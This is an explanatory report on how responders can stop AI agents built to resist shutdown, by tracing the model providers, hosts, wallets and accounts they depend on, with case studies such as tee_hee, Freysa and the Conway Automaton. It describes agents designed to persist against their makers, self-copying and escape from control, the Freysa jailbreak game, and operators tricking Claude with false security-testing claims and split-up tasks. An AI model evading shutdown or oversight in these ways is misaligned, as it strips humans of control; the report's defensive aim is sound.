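# How to stop an AI agent designed to be unstoppable: the services it still depends on

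## What makes an AI agent hard to stop, and what counts as stopping it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as posting messages, writing code or moving money, and then carries them out through other software. Nearly every agent in use has an owner who pays for the computer and the model, holds the passwords, and can kill the process at any time. Since 2024, some cryptocurrency developers have tried to build irrevocable agents, which no single party, including the maker, can retake control of or shut down. The most frequently mentioned examples are Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue tokens and create successor agents.

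In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and found that the main attraction was trust. People who put money under an agent's control want to know that the developer cannot steal it, and the surest way to show this is to make sure the developer never holds the keys. That guarantee also leaves the developer without an off switch.

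An agent without an owner still depends on suppliers. Somebody runs the model it queries, somebody else owns the machine it runs on, and a company backs the digital dollars in its wallet. Any of them might refuse to keep serving it. A service is a chokepoint if its provider can refuse the agent. An agent's dependency stack is the full list of services it needs and who controls each one.

### The parts of an agent

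A language model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model a description of the agent's role, its goal, the tools it may use, and notes on what has happened so far. The model returns text that names an action. The program performs that action with the matching tool, such as a web browser or a payment function, adds the result to the notes, and calls the model again. The notes are the agent's memory, and they are stored outside the model, whose weights (its internal numbers) stay the same between calls.

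Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that anyone can reconfigure an open-source harness into a different agent within hours. The model is harder to get. Most agents pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each call to its model, so a ban on the account can halt the loop at once. Open-weight models make such bans less effective because anyone can download and run their files.

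These agents use blockchains for money. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Moving funds out of an address requires a signature made with that address's private key, a long secret number. The network checks the signature and does not require a name or a bank. A program can hold its own key just as a person can, with no bank or exchange in between, which is called self-custody. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by all those computers. Its author can change or withdraw it later only if the original code allows it.

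Smart contracts are poorly suited to running a language model. Every validating computer has to repeat every step of a contract, so the network charges for computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a research group that spans several universities, concludes that heavier work has to happen elsewhere. Language models need a great deal of computation, so in practice an irrevocable agent that uses one depends on at least one ordinary machine, which has an owner and needs electricity.

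The prices of cryptocurrencies like ether swing too much for paying bills, so agents mostly pay in stablecoins. These are tokens that hold the value of an ordinary currency, usually because a company keeps reserves behind them. The two best known are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Both companies can freeze their tokens at an address so that they can't be moved, and Allen and colleagues note that the companies do so at the request of sanctions authorities.

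The last ingredient is the trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can also provide a signed proof of which program is running inside, which is called remote attestation. Enclaves are also available on the graphics processors that run language models. Nvidia's version became generally available in June 2024, and according to the survey, the slowdown is under 7 percent for a small model and close to nothing for large ones. Enclaves were designed to withstand software attacks, including those by a cloud company's own administrator, but the server versions are less resistant to physical tampering because their designers traded some of that protection for speed.

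### How builders remove the off switch

The program starts inside an enclave and generates its private keys there, so the keys never exist anywhere else. The hardware then issues an attestation containing a fingerprint of the program, which outsiders compare with the published source code. The attestation proves only which program is running. People conclude that nobody else holds the keys by reading the code and finding no way for a key to leave. Allen and colleagues explain that attestation alone cannot support this conclusion if the builder keeps the code secret.

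Developers may also lack access to the agent's other credentials. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had no access to their agent's email or Twitter account. The agent's wallet receives what it earns from trading, services or its own token, and the agent uses that money to pay for computing and model calls. As long as the payments arrive, the suppliers have no commercial reason to cut it off.

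Whoever controls the agent's updates or hosts it may still be able to stop it. Software needs updates, and somebody may have kept the right to install them. The same developer said that this right could be held through a single key, by a group of key holders or by a vote of token holders. If one person holds the update key, that person can stop the agent, even if its website says nobody can. The host can also shut the agent down without seeing into the enclave, because an enclave protects secrecy and correctness but doesn't keep the program running.

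### Three definitions of an unstoppable agent

Researchers have given this kind of system several names, and the differences matter to a responder.

Allen and colleagues define "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Someone may deploy such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary service agent may escape its sandbox and become independent by copying itself. The definition describes an outcome and gives no way to recognise such an agent in advance. The survey treats how to detect and shut down these agents as an open research question.

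Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, start from economics. Their self-sovereign agent can work without live human oversight, earn and spend enough to sustain itself, move or copy itself between hosts, and adapt when conditions change. They arrange the way there in four levels. A Level 1 agent lives on a sponsor's accounts, and ending it is trivial. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own money and its expected revenue covers its costs over some period:

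E[R] ≥ C(model calls) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

A Level 2 agent depends on one host or one account. Shutting that down disables the agent, however much money it has, and can take only an afternoon. A Level 3 agent can start new copies elsewhere, and it persists as long as new copies appear faster than they are removed. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and tactics in response to countermeasures.

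Qu and colleagues do not claim that Level 4 agents exist. To show how far current agents are from that level, they cite a 2025 result in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance jobs in a benchmark. That result is too old to be a good guide to what current models could earn. Their criticism of how agents are measured seems more durable. They found no comprehensive benchmark that counts both an agent's revenue and its running costs, so nobody can say with confidence how close today's agents are to breaking even.

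*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the systems beneath it resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. Hardness rises when execution spreads over many machines, the agent alone holds its keys, rule changes need broad agreement, money is available from several sources, nobody can edit the code, and earlier design choices are difficult to undo. Because hardness depends on the setting, the same program is easier to stop on a rented cloud server than inside an enclave on a decentralized GPU marketplace, a network where independent owners rent out computers for crypto.

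These definitions can give different results for the same agent. A rigid trading script in an unchangeable smart contract is very hard in Hu and Rong's sense but far from self-sovereign, because it cannot adapt. A clever agent that moves between ordinary cloud companies reaches Level 3, although each host could easily remove it. Responders can use hardness to find an agent's weak points, and the levels to judge whether one well-chosen refusal of service will stop it or a longer campaign is needed. They should call an agent unstoppable only after attempts to stop it have failed.

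### Can anyone obey an order to stop?

Hu and Rong write that there may be no identifiable actor able to comply with an order to terminate an agent on hard infrastructure. They attribute this to "architectural impossibility" rather than defiance. Earlier in the same paper, they describe such an agent as drawing protection from every layer of its stack "while remaining vulnerable to failures at any layer". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the failure of one layer stops the agent, then anyone who can make that layer fail for this agent can stop it.

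Their stack has six layers. The last column of the table adds what seems to remain within the power of the people at each.

| Layer | What it contains | What its operators cannot do, according to Hu and Rong | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables, data centres, wireless links | Judge the encrypted traffic they carry | Disconnect a site or a customer |
| Internet protocol | Routing of data between addresses | See what the data is for | Stop carrying traffic for an address |
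| Blockchain | Ledger and smart contracts | Single out one contract without breaking the network's rules | Change the rules, if a large majority agrees |
| Marketplace | Matching of tasks with rented machines | Inspect a task that runs in an enclave | Withdraw or switch off a machine |
| Enclave | Hardware isolation | Read or alter the contents | Cut the power, if they own the machine |
| Agent | Model weights, logic, memory, keys | Override the program from outside | Use an update right or kill switch, if the maker left one |

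Almost everything in the third column concerns orders that require somebody to look inside. Hu and Rong later make the narrower claim that operators cannot comply with "content-based orders", which is correct. A host cannot obey an order to stop the agent promoting a particular token, but can obey an order to switch off a particular machine. However, the host may be unable to find out which of its machines holds the agent, and this accounts for much of the responder's difficulty.

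The stack also leaves out the suppliers most likely to cooperate. It places the model weights inside the enclave with everything else, yet a manager interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that the models are not on the blockchain and that agents interact on centralized platforms. Hu and Rong themselves identify Truth Terminal's social media account as its weak point, but they place it in an "application layer" that is not one of the stack's six layers. The stack also omits model companies, stablecoin issuers, exchanges and domain registrars, which have terms of service and staff who handle complaints, and which a court can locate.

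People who build these agents seem to agree that most are fragile. "Most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access," one game developer said in the interviews. Another described a kill switch on Spore.fun that stopped the server from running an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks, although Hu and Rong present the platform's agents as ones that even their developers cannot terminate. This testimony comes from a small group and nobody tested it by cutting anything off, but it goes against the group's commercial interest.

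The strong claim holds for a pure smart contract. Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of crypto payments, kept operating after a Dutch court sent one of its founders to prison. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong call this an incapacitation gap, meaning that the authorities can find the responsible person, but punishing that person does not affect the running system. In an accountability gap, by contrast, there is no responsible person to find. Both gaps concern the maker, but an agent built around a language model also has suppliers, and the authorities can issue an order to a supplier without knowing who the maker is or having the maker's cooperation.

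Qu and colleagues would reply that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of such agents, because execution can spread across providers and countries. This is probably true of the class as a whole, but a responder dealing with one particular agent needs to know whether the next provider will host it.

### Four outcomes

People use "stopped" for several different states of affairs, and a good deal of confusion comes from this.

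Halting means that no copy of the agent's loop is running anywhere. Most people have this outcome in mind, but it is hard to confirm. An infrastructure developer told Hu and colleagues how difficult it is to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly.

Starving means that the agent can no longer pay its costs. It takes effect only when the agent's runway ends, which is the number of days it can cover those costs from money it can still spend. Qu and colleagues cite a model developer's figure of about one dollar an hour for running an agent on a cheap model. At that price, $10,000 lasts more than 400 days without any income, but if $9,000 of it is frozen, the rest lasts about six weeks. Starvation is also reversible. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) write that an agent on a blockchain "can only go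 bankrupt", and that anyone who tops up its wallet decades later will revive it. This assumes that the agent's program and memory have survived. If a hosting company wipes the agent's disk for non-payment, starvation may become a real halt, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

Responders can cut off an agent's reach without shutting it down, for example by suspending its social account or blocking its token transfers. The agent keeps running but can do much less harm. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the outside services an agent uses, with stablecoin issuers freezing funds and websites delisting the agent, and they compare this to quarantine. If an agent is committing fraud through one account, closing that account may stop most of the harm.

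The fourth outcome is that the agent has moved to another service that does the same job, found either by the agent itself or by a sympathiser with a copy of its code. To the provider, this looks the same as success because the account is closed and the traffic is gone. It is unclear how easily agents can do this alone. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the separate steps of copying themselves to outside servers but not the whole sequence, with identity checks a particular obstacle. Those tests predate the strongest current models.

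Qu and colleagues' Level 3 compares the average rate at which an agent makes new copies with the average rate at which copies are taken down. This works for a large population of copies, but an agent with one live copy and no backup is stopped by the first successful takedown, however quickly it could have multiplied. Early action therefore matters more than the formula suggests.

### Five questions for every chokepoint

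Refusing service to an AI agent may stop it or only make it move elsewhere, depending on details that differ between suppliers. Asking the same five questions about each supplier reveals those details.

1. Can the provider act? It needs both the technical power to refuse the agent and a way to tell which customer, address or machine the agent is.
2. Will it? Infrastructure companies have respectable reasons for not policing what runs on top of them, and some networks advertise that they never will.
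3. How fast? A day is quick against a runway of a year and slow against an agent that can change hosts in an hour.
4. What substitute exists, at what price, and how long does the move take? A cheaper model that is too weak for the agent's work is hardly a substitute at all.
5. Who else is harmed? Closing one account may affect nobody but the agent. The game developer who thought most agents fragile also said that one written entirely into smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, and with it the business of everyone else who uses it.

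## Finding out what a given agent depends on

A responder can ask these five questions only about suppliers they know of, so they start by listing the services the agent uses. For each service, they note who provides it, how that provider would recognise the agent (by an account name, a wallet address or a machine's network address), and what evidence there is that the agent uses it. They also note the date, because agents can change suppliers.

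It helps to grade the evidence for each entry. An entry is documented if the maker or someone else with direct knowledge has described it, inferred if it follows from other facts, and unknown if neither applies. A documented entry may still be wrong, since makers have reasons to exaggerate their agents' independence.

### Five places to look

If the maker has published the agent's code and configuration, these are the easiest place to start. The program has to contain the address of every service it calls, or read it from a settings file. A responder can tell from these addresses which company supplies the model, which server connects the agent to its blockchain, and where the agent saves its memory. Even the folder names can help. In the code of Conway Research's *Automaton*, a template for agents meant to cover their own running costs, one folder holds the code for using Conway's cloud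 and another holds the monitor for the agent's credit balance. Published code may be out of date, though, and an Automaton can edit its own source code while it runs. It logs these changes, and its creator has the right to audit them, so a responder can ask the creator what has changed.

The responder can next check the agent's wallet. Payments on most blockchains are public, so a responder who knows the agent's address can list its outgoing transfers with a block explorer, a website for searching the ledger, and group them by recipient. Small, regular payments of similar size are usually bills. Recipients appear as long numbers, but explorers label some of the well-known ones and some suppliers publish theirs. The responder can also buy something cheap from a suspected supplier and see whether the money goes to the same address. Incoming transfers show who regularly tops up the wallet. Those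 people belong on the list too because, as Hu and Fangting point out, a bankrupt agent can start again as soon as somebody sends it money.

An agent's blockchain payments may not show every service it depends on. If the agent buys prepaid credit, the blockchain records the purchase but not what the agent spent the credit on. If it buys model access from a reseller, the model company doesn't appear. A hosting bill that the maker pays by credit card doesn't appear either.

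For an agent in an enclave, the responder should also check the attestation. The developers of tee_hee, an experimental agent with its own account on X, described theirs in a post published by Nous Research, an AI company. The signed certificate has four important fields:

- a fingerprint of the entire virtual machine and its start-up settings
- a field that the program fills in itself, for example with a public key or an account name
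- the hardware configuration, including whether the firmware is a version known to be secure
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the processor

If the fingerprint matches one computed from the published code, what that code shows about updates, kill switches and outside services also applies to the running program. The four fields don't include the machine's location. An old certificate proves only what was running when the hardware signed it.

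Outsiders can identify some of the services behind an agent's domains and accounts. A registration look-up shows which company registered a web address, and the domain's technical records lead to whoever hosts the site or to a company that relays traffic for the real host. Some agents also appear in a registry under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that gives each agent an identity token. The token points to an "agent card", a description of the agent stored outside the blockchain (Suzuki 2026, *Internalising the Identity Primitive*). Somebody has to host that card, and any web addresses on it are worth looking up. Anyone can see a social account's posts, but only the platform knows which email address or phone number can reset the password.

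A responder has to ask people the remaining questions: who can install an update, who receives the password-reset email, who pays for the server, and whether whoever pays could switch it off. The responder should check the answers wherever possible. On the Solana blockchain, for instance, anyone can look up a program's upgrade authority, the key that can replace its code. Recovery emails have no such public record, so the platform or the mailbox provider has to confirm them.

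### tee_hee and its X account

tee_hee appeared in late 2024. Its makers, from Nous Research and the crypto research group Flashbots, wanted to settle a common doubt about AI accounts on social media, namely whether a human is secretly writing the posts. They thought a promise not to interfere was worth little, because a developer who has seen a password cannot prove that they've forgotten it. So they had the enclave take the account away from them.

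Nous Research lists five conditions for an agent to have sole control of its X account. The program must generate the account's password inside the enclave and never release it. Nobody outside the enclave can have a way to reset that password, so the account can't have a phone number attached and only the agent can have access to the linked mailbox. The mailbox must either run inside the enclave or be impossible to recover without its own password. The developers chose a Cock.li account because the service doesn't require a recovery address. No other app can keep permission to use the X account. Finally, the program must end every earlier login session.

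For the handover, the developers gave the program an email address and its password. Using a browser inside the enclave, the program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options and changed the password. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the mailbox, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and old sessions. It also obtained an access token, which lets software post without logging in again, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes. Immediately after the password change, the hardware signed an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone who has checked the code can conclude that only the program had the password at that moment.

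The developers described this as setting a "pet rock free". By their own account, though, the agent relied on several other parties. Its model came through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to model companies, and the developers trusted it to run those requests faithfully. The whole agent ran on one machine, which they could unplug. They had also programmed the enclave to end the agent's exclusive control seven days after launch by printing the account credentials to a log, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI.

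After the handover, X could still suspend the account, cancel the token or give somebody else access. The developers seem to have understood this. They wrote that X is not a "native substrate" for agents and that life would be easier for agents if platforms ran part of their login systems inside enclaves. The mailbox is a less obvious weak point. Whoever administers the mail server could probably reset the mailbox password, then use the mailbox to reset the X password. Nous Research doesn't discuss this, and a responder would need firm legal grounds to ask the administrator to do it.

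Someone might have had some trouble checking the attestation from the announcement alone, because the announcement has "TODO" in place of the locations of the application image and the virtual machine image, although it links to the code and the fingerprint further down. It gives no figures for income. tee_hee could send and receive ether, but its makers attached no token to it, so they were probably paying for the model and the server themselves.

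### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Freysa

Accounts disagree on whether Truth Terminal ran its own social media account. Hu and Rong write that it did. According to Nous Research, a human had to copy the model's output and post it by hand, and both the AI and its creator, Andy Ayrey, held the account and the wallet's private key. Nous Research was promoting a rival design at the time, and it acknowledged that the operators may have relayed the output faithfully. If its description was right, Truth Terminal depended on a human to post even if the operators changed nothing, and anyone could have silenced it by persuading Ayrey to stop posting.

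Hu and Rong report that the agent secured $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and that an associated token, GOAT, reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. Supporters launched the token, and its valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. A responder can learn little from that figure about how long the agent can keep paying for services, which depends on how many tokens it holds, what they would sell for, and who can sign transactions with them.

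Spore.fun is closer to a truly locked system. Hu and Rong describe it as built on Eliza OS, a software framework for agents, and on the enclave cloud of the company Phala. Each agent starts by issuing a token on a decentralized exchange and runs on the money this raises. In a comparison of such systems, Suzuki classifies Spore.fun as relying on trust in the hardware vendor, and gives Intel and Phala as the examples. So identifiable companies make the locks that keep the developers out. The agents also need people to keep buying their tokens. The kill switch that one developer described to Hu and colleagues suggests that the makers expected some agents to fail. The number that failed and the amount the others earned are unknown.

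Freysa became known in November 2024 through a game in which people paid to send it messages and tried to talk it into giving away the money in its wallet, which its instructions forbade. After several hundred attempts in total, one player succeeded. The episode is good evidence that a persuasive user could move the agent's funds, but it doesn't help identify who supplied the model or the computers. The payments went through a public blockchain, so a responder would do best to begin with the wallet.

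### The Conway Automaton

On 17 February 2026, the engineer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton as the first AI able to pay for itself, improve itself and copy itself with no person involved. Its README, the introductory document that comes with its code, describes it as an agent with "no human operator required" that stops existing if it cannot pay.

A person starts each agent. On the first run, a set-up program creates an Ethereum wallet and asks for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", the instruction the agent will work from. The agent also uses the wallet to log in. It signs a message with the wallet's private key and receives an access key for Conway's services, without giving a name or an email address. After that it runs in a loop, and its behaviour depends on its balance. With enough credit, it uses a leading model. As the credit falls, it switches to a cheaper model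 and drops non-essential tasks. If the credit falls further, it keeps model use to a minimum while it looks for any source of revenue, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

The agent can pay for services through x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. It uses 402, a long-standing but previously little-used web server code that means "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with this code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment with its wallet key and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server, or an intermediary acting for it, checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain, and the server delivers what the agent asked for. Nobody has to open an account or enter a card number. The settlement is useful to responders because it leaves a public record linking the agent's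 wallet to the supplier's address.

The Automaton buys almost everything from Conway Research, which sells it virtual Linux machines, web domains and access to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi models for stablecoins. Its identity is registered on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase operates. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that no single component is new, since agent wallets, x402 and software that wakes an agent at intervals already existed. Conway combined them and required the agent to earn enough to cover its own running costs. In practice, this also gave the agent a single supplier that could withdraw its computer, its model and its means of buying domains at the same time. Wen writes in the README that he "bought more baremetal servers" for the cloud, so a responder could identify the owner of at least some of the hardware.

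However, an Automaton may be running somewhere Conway can't shut it down. Anyone may copy and modify the code, and the instructions begin with commands that a user can type on an ordinary computer. A responder should confirm where an Automaton is running before relying on Conway to stop it.

The human operator is also more involved than the definition implies. The creator can read the agent's logs, audit every change to its code and add money with a single command. "No human operator required" fairly describes the daily loop, but it leaves out the person who wrote the agent's purpose and may be paying its bills.

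### Is the Automaton sovereign?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen within days. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he objected that the Automaton runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that calling it self-sovereign encourages the belief that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". He also argued that agents like this put more distance between an AI's actions and human feedback, which raises the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

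*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises Wen's case that models are already intelligent enough but are held back because a person has to be involved whenever they rent a server or buy a domain. On his website, he describes this as a lack of permission. He also expects agents to outnumber people as the cost of running models falls, and thinks it safer to develop their autonomy in the open than in private. Bankless reports a related defence from the developer Nader Dabit, who said that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments whose importance became clear only later.

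These arguments may be good reasons to build the Automaton, but they don't answer Buterin's objection about suppliers. Wen calls an agent sovereign if it can buy what it needs without a human opening an account. Buterin asks whether the agent still has to trust a central company, which is much closer to what a responder wants to know. The README supports him, because Claude, GPT and Gemini are available only on terms that their developers set. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* likewise points out that wallets do nothing to decentralize the model behind an agent.

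Conway is probably better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to act against a particular Automaton, so Buterin's examples may not be the best places to apply pressure. The agent buys its model access through Conway, so OpenAI and Anthropic may see only Conway as their customer and be unable to tell one Automaton from another. The Automaton can also choose among several models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so no single model company can be sure of stopping it.

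There is little evidence on whether Automatons can support themselves. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, quotes a claim on Wen's website that the first Automaton "is earning", with no amount given. Bankless considered it unverified that Conway could deliver at any meaningful scale.

The most detailed account is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article published under the name Tiphis on the programmers' site Dev.to. It is presented as the work of an Automaton called Fortune Cat, but nobody has confirmed who wrote it. According to the article, the agent had run for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 in credit left, and had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped because of network faults, timeouts or lack of credit. The article lists writing articles for tips as the agent's main source of income but doesn't give its earnings. At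 the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for a cheap model, $7.61 would last less than eight hours, although Fortune Cat's actual costs may have been lower.

The article is more useful for identifying the services the agent depends on. Tiphis mentions Conway Cloud, payment in USDC, a default model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and a Dev.to account that would face a ban for publishing more than two articles a day. If the article is genuine, Fortune Cat was earning its income through that account. The article ends with a wallet address for tips, where a responder could begin tracing payments.

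### A Solana agent with four conditions

Keisuke Suzuki, a researcher at Hokkaido University, built an agent whose maker did give up one form of control for good. It uses a very small neural network of 416 weights instead of a language model, and the weights follow from the agent's private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that expands a secret into as many random-looking numbers as needed. The same key always produces the same weights W. A program on Solana stores a fingerprint of W when the agent starts. For every later step, the agent must supply both a signature made with sk and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it used the right weights without revealing them. Solana rejects the step if either check fails. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki irreversibly gave up the authority to change the programs that enforce these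 rules.

The rules are now beyond the operator's control, but the agent isn't. Suzuki lists four conditions for its continued operation:

1. Solana keeps producing blocks.
2. The agent's account stays above a minimum balance.
3. Somebody runs the prover, the software outside the blockchain that creates the proofs.
4. A designated oracle, a key holder who vouches for the agent's input data, signs that data at every step.

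In the recorded runs, the operator controlled the prover and the oracle key, and could stop the agent by withholding either. The operator could also seize the agent by copying its private key. Even the second condition depended on the operator, who put the initial money into the account and funded the transaction fees.

This is the only one of the six agents whose remaining running time can be calculated exactly, though in steps rather than days. The account began with 12,000,000 lamports (a lamport is a billionth of a SOL, Solana's currency), and each step cost 10,000. After 168 steps, 10,320,000 remained. The program stops at 10,000,000, so the agent had 32 steps left. Suzuki also drained a disposable agent's account below the minimum and confirmed that Solana rejected its next step. Few claims about how to stop an agent have been tested. The result is limited, however, because the agents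 ran on Solana's test network, where the currency is free and worthless, and the agent earned nothing. A third party could also top up the account, as with any wallet.

Suzuki says these controls may be temporary. An agent with its own income would no longer need the operator's money. Shared custody of its key and a committee in place of the single oracle would remove the other two controls. He argues that anyone who plans to let such an agent earn and reproduce should first build in a way for a group to pause it by vote. Responders therefore have good reason to recheck the entries in a dependency stack before relying on them.

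### The six agents compared

In the table, D means documented, I means inferred, and U means unknown from the accounts above. The Automaton's row is among the fullest partly because its maker sells the services listed there and so advertises them.

| Agent | Model | Compute | Money | Accounts | Domains | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tee_hee | D: OpenRouter. U: the company behind it | D: one machine with an Intel enclave | D: ether wallet. I: developers paid the bills | D: X, Cock.li | U | D: developers could unplug it and received the credentials after seven days |
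| Truth Terminal | U | U | D: $50,000 in bitcoin. U: what it can still spend | D: X, shared with its creator | U | D: a person posted its output, according to Nous Research |
| Spore.fun agents | U | D: Phala's enclave cloud | D: sales of their own tokens | U | I: the platform's own site | D: a kill switch on the server, according to one developer |
| Freysa | U | U | I: fees from players | U | I: the game's website | I: the makers of the game |
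| Conway Automaton | D: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, through Conway | D: Conway Cloud. I: possibly other machines | D: stablecoins. I: USDC, from one unconfirmed account | D: Conway access key. I: Dev.to in one case | D: bought through Conway | D: creator writes the first prompt, can audit it and add funds |
| Solana agent | D: its own small network | D: the operator's computer | D: test currency from the operator | I: none | I: none | D: holds the agent's key and the oracle key, and runs the prover |

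## Revoking access to the language model

Most agents rent their language model. It runs on computers that the model's developer controls, and the agent's harness reaches it over the internet. With every call, the harness sends the text for the model to read and an API key, a long secret string that identifies a customer's account. The developer's servers check the key first, and if the developer has revoked it, they don't pass the text to the model.

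*Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, helps explain why agents rent access to a language model. The files that distinguish one agent from another on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. An agent can copy its own files to a new machine in about a second, but it still needs somebody to supply the model.

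### What fails and what keeps running

After a revocation, the servers return an error to the agent's next call, usually code 401 (failed authentication) or 403 (access refused). The change may take a few minutes to reach every server, and a reply already under way may finish. The agent's loop then stalls because the model no longer supplies the next action. Depending on its design, the harness may shut down, keep retrying, or switch to a second supplier listed in its settings. If those settings are public, a responder should check for a second supplier before asking the first one to act.

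Providers can refuse service at several levels, and a reseller can refuse it too.

| Measure | What stops | What may continue | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider revokes one key | Calls made with that key | Other keys on the same account | Any other program that uses the key |
| Provider bans an account | Every key on the account | Accounts with other providers | Everyone who shares the account |
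| Provider bans an organisation | All accounts it has linked to that organisation | Accounts it hasn't linked | Members with legitimate uses |
| Reseller drops one customer | That customer's access to every model the reseller sells | Access through another reseller | Usually nobody |

Losing the model doesn't stop the agent's ordinary software. Its wallet can still receive money, and code that follows fixed rules can still run, for example to sell a token at a given price. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group with scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Once written, a job like that may not need a model. A responder should therefore identify which of the agent's activities run on a timer or a fixed rule, and deal with those separately.

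Revocation is also easy to reverse. It leaves the agent's program, memory and money intact, so a new key is enough to restart it.

### Why an enclave doesn't help

The provider checks the API key on its own servers, where the agent's enclave has no effect. tee_hee's enclave hid the agent's account passwords from the agent's developers, but the agent still had to send every request for text to OpenRouter.

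The model provider can usually see much more than the host. Unless the model also runs in an enclave, the provider's computers need each request in readable form, including the agent's role, goal and recent notes. Hu and Rong's argument that operators can't obey content-based orders therefore doesn't apply to most hosted models. A court could order the provider to find an agent that promotes a particular token and refuse its requests.

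This works best if the provider keeps searchable records. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their requests. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evade its controls.

### Noticing the agent and linking its traffic

Someone has to notice the agent before a provider can cut off its access to the language model. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls this the first challenge, because an agent that does nothing flagrantly illegal looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

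The best-documented case of a provider finding and removing a largely automated operation is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The provider faced much the same detection problem as it would with an irrevocable agent, although GTG-1002's operators could stop the operation at any time.

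The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their framework also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, with several operations per second at its peak.

An irrevocable agent may generate much less traffic. tee_hee posted every 30 minutes, so volume alone would hardly attract attention. However, a harness normally sends the same description of the agent's role and goal with every call, and a provider could search for that description across accounts. Anthropic found similar repetition in influence operations, where operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

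The instructions may look innocent, though. One app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was presenting the profiles as real people and charging users to message them.

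Evidence from outside the provider can fill this gap. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader influence operation built around a website. A responder can give the provider the exact text of an agent's posts and the times they appeared. If the provider keeps records, it can look for an account that received the same text from the model shortly before.

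### When a reseller holds the account

Many agents buy access to their model through a routing service such as OpenRouter or, like the Automaton, through Conway, instead of having an account with the model's developer. The developer may see only the reseller as its customer. If the developer bans the reseller's account, it cuts off everyone who buys through that reseller.

The reseller is therefore usually the right company to approach first. It knows which account or wallet paid for the calls, and it can end the agent's access to all the models it sells, whereas a ban by one developer would leave other developers' models available. If the reseller won't act, the developer can threaten to close the reseller's own account.

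Unauthorised resellers are less likely to help. Anthropic traced one account to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application through the relay for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. An investigator who treated the account as one user would have mixed that customer's work with the other customers'.

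Resellers may also lie about what they sell. Anthropic describes a group that offered cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. A responder who relies on the model named in an agent's settings could therefore persuade the wrong company to revoke access, and the agent would keep running.

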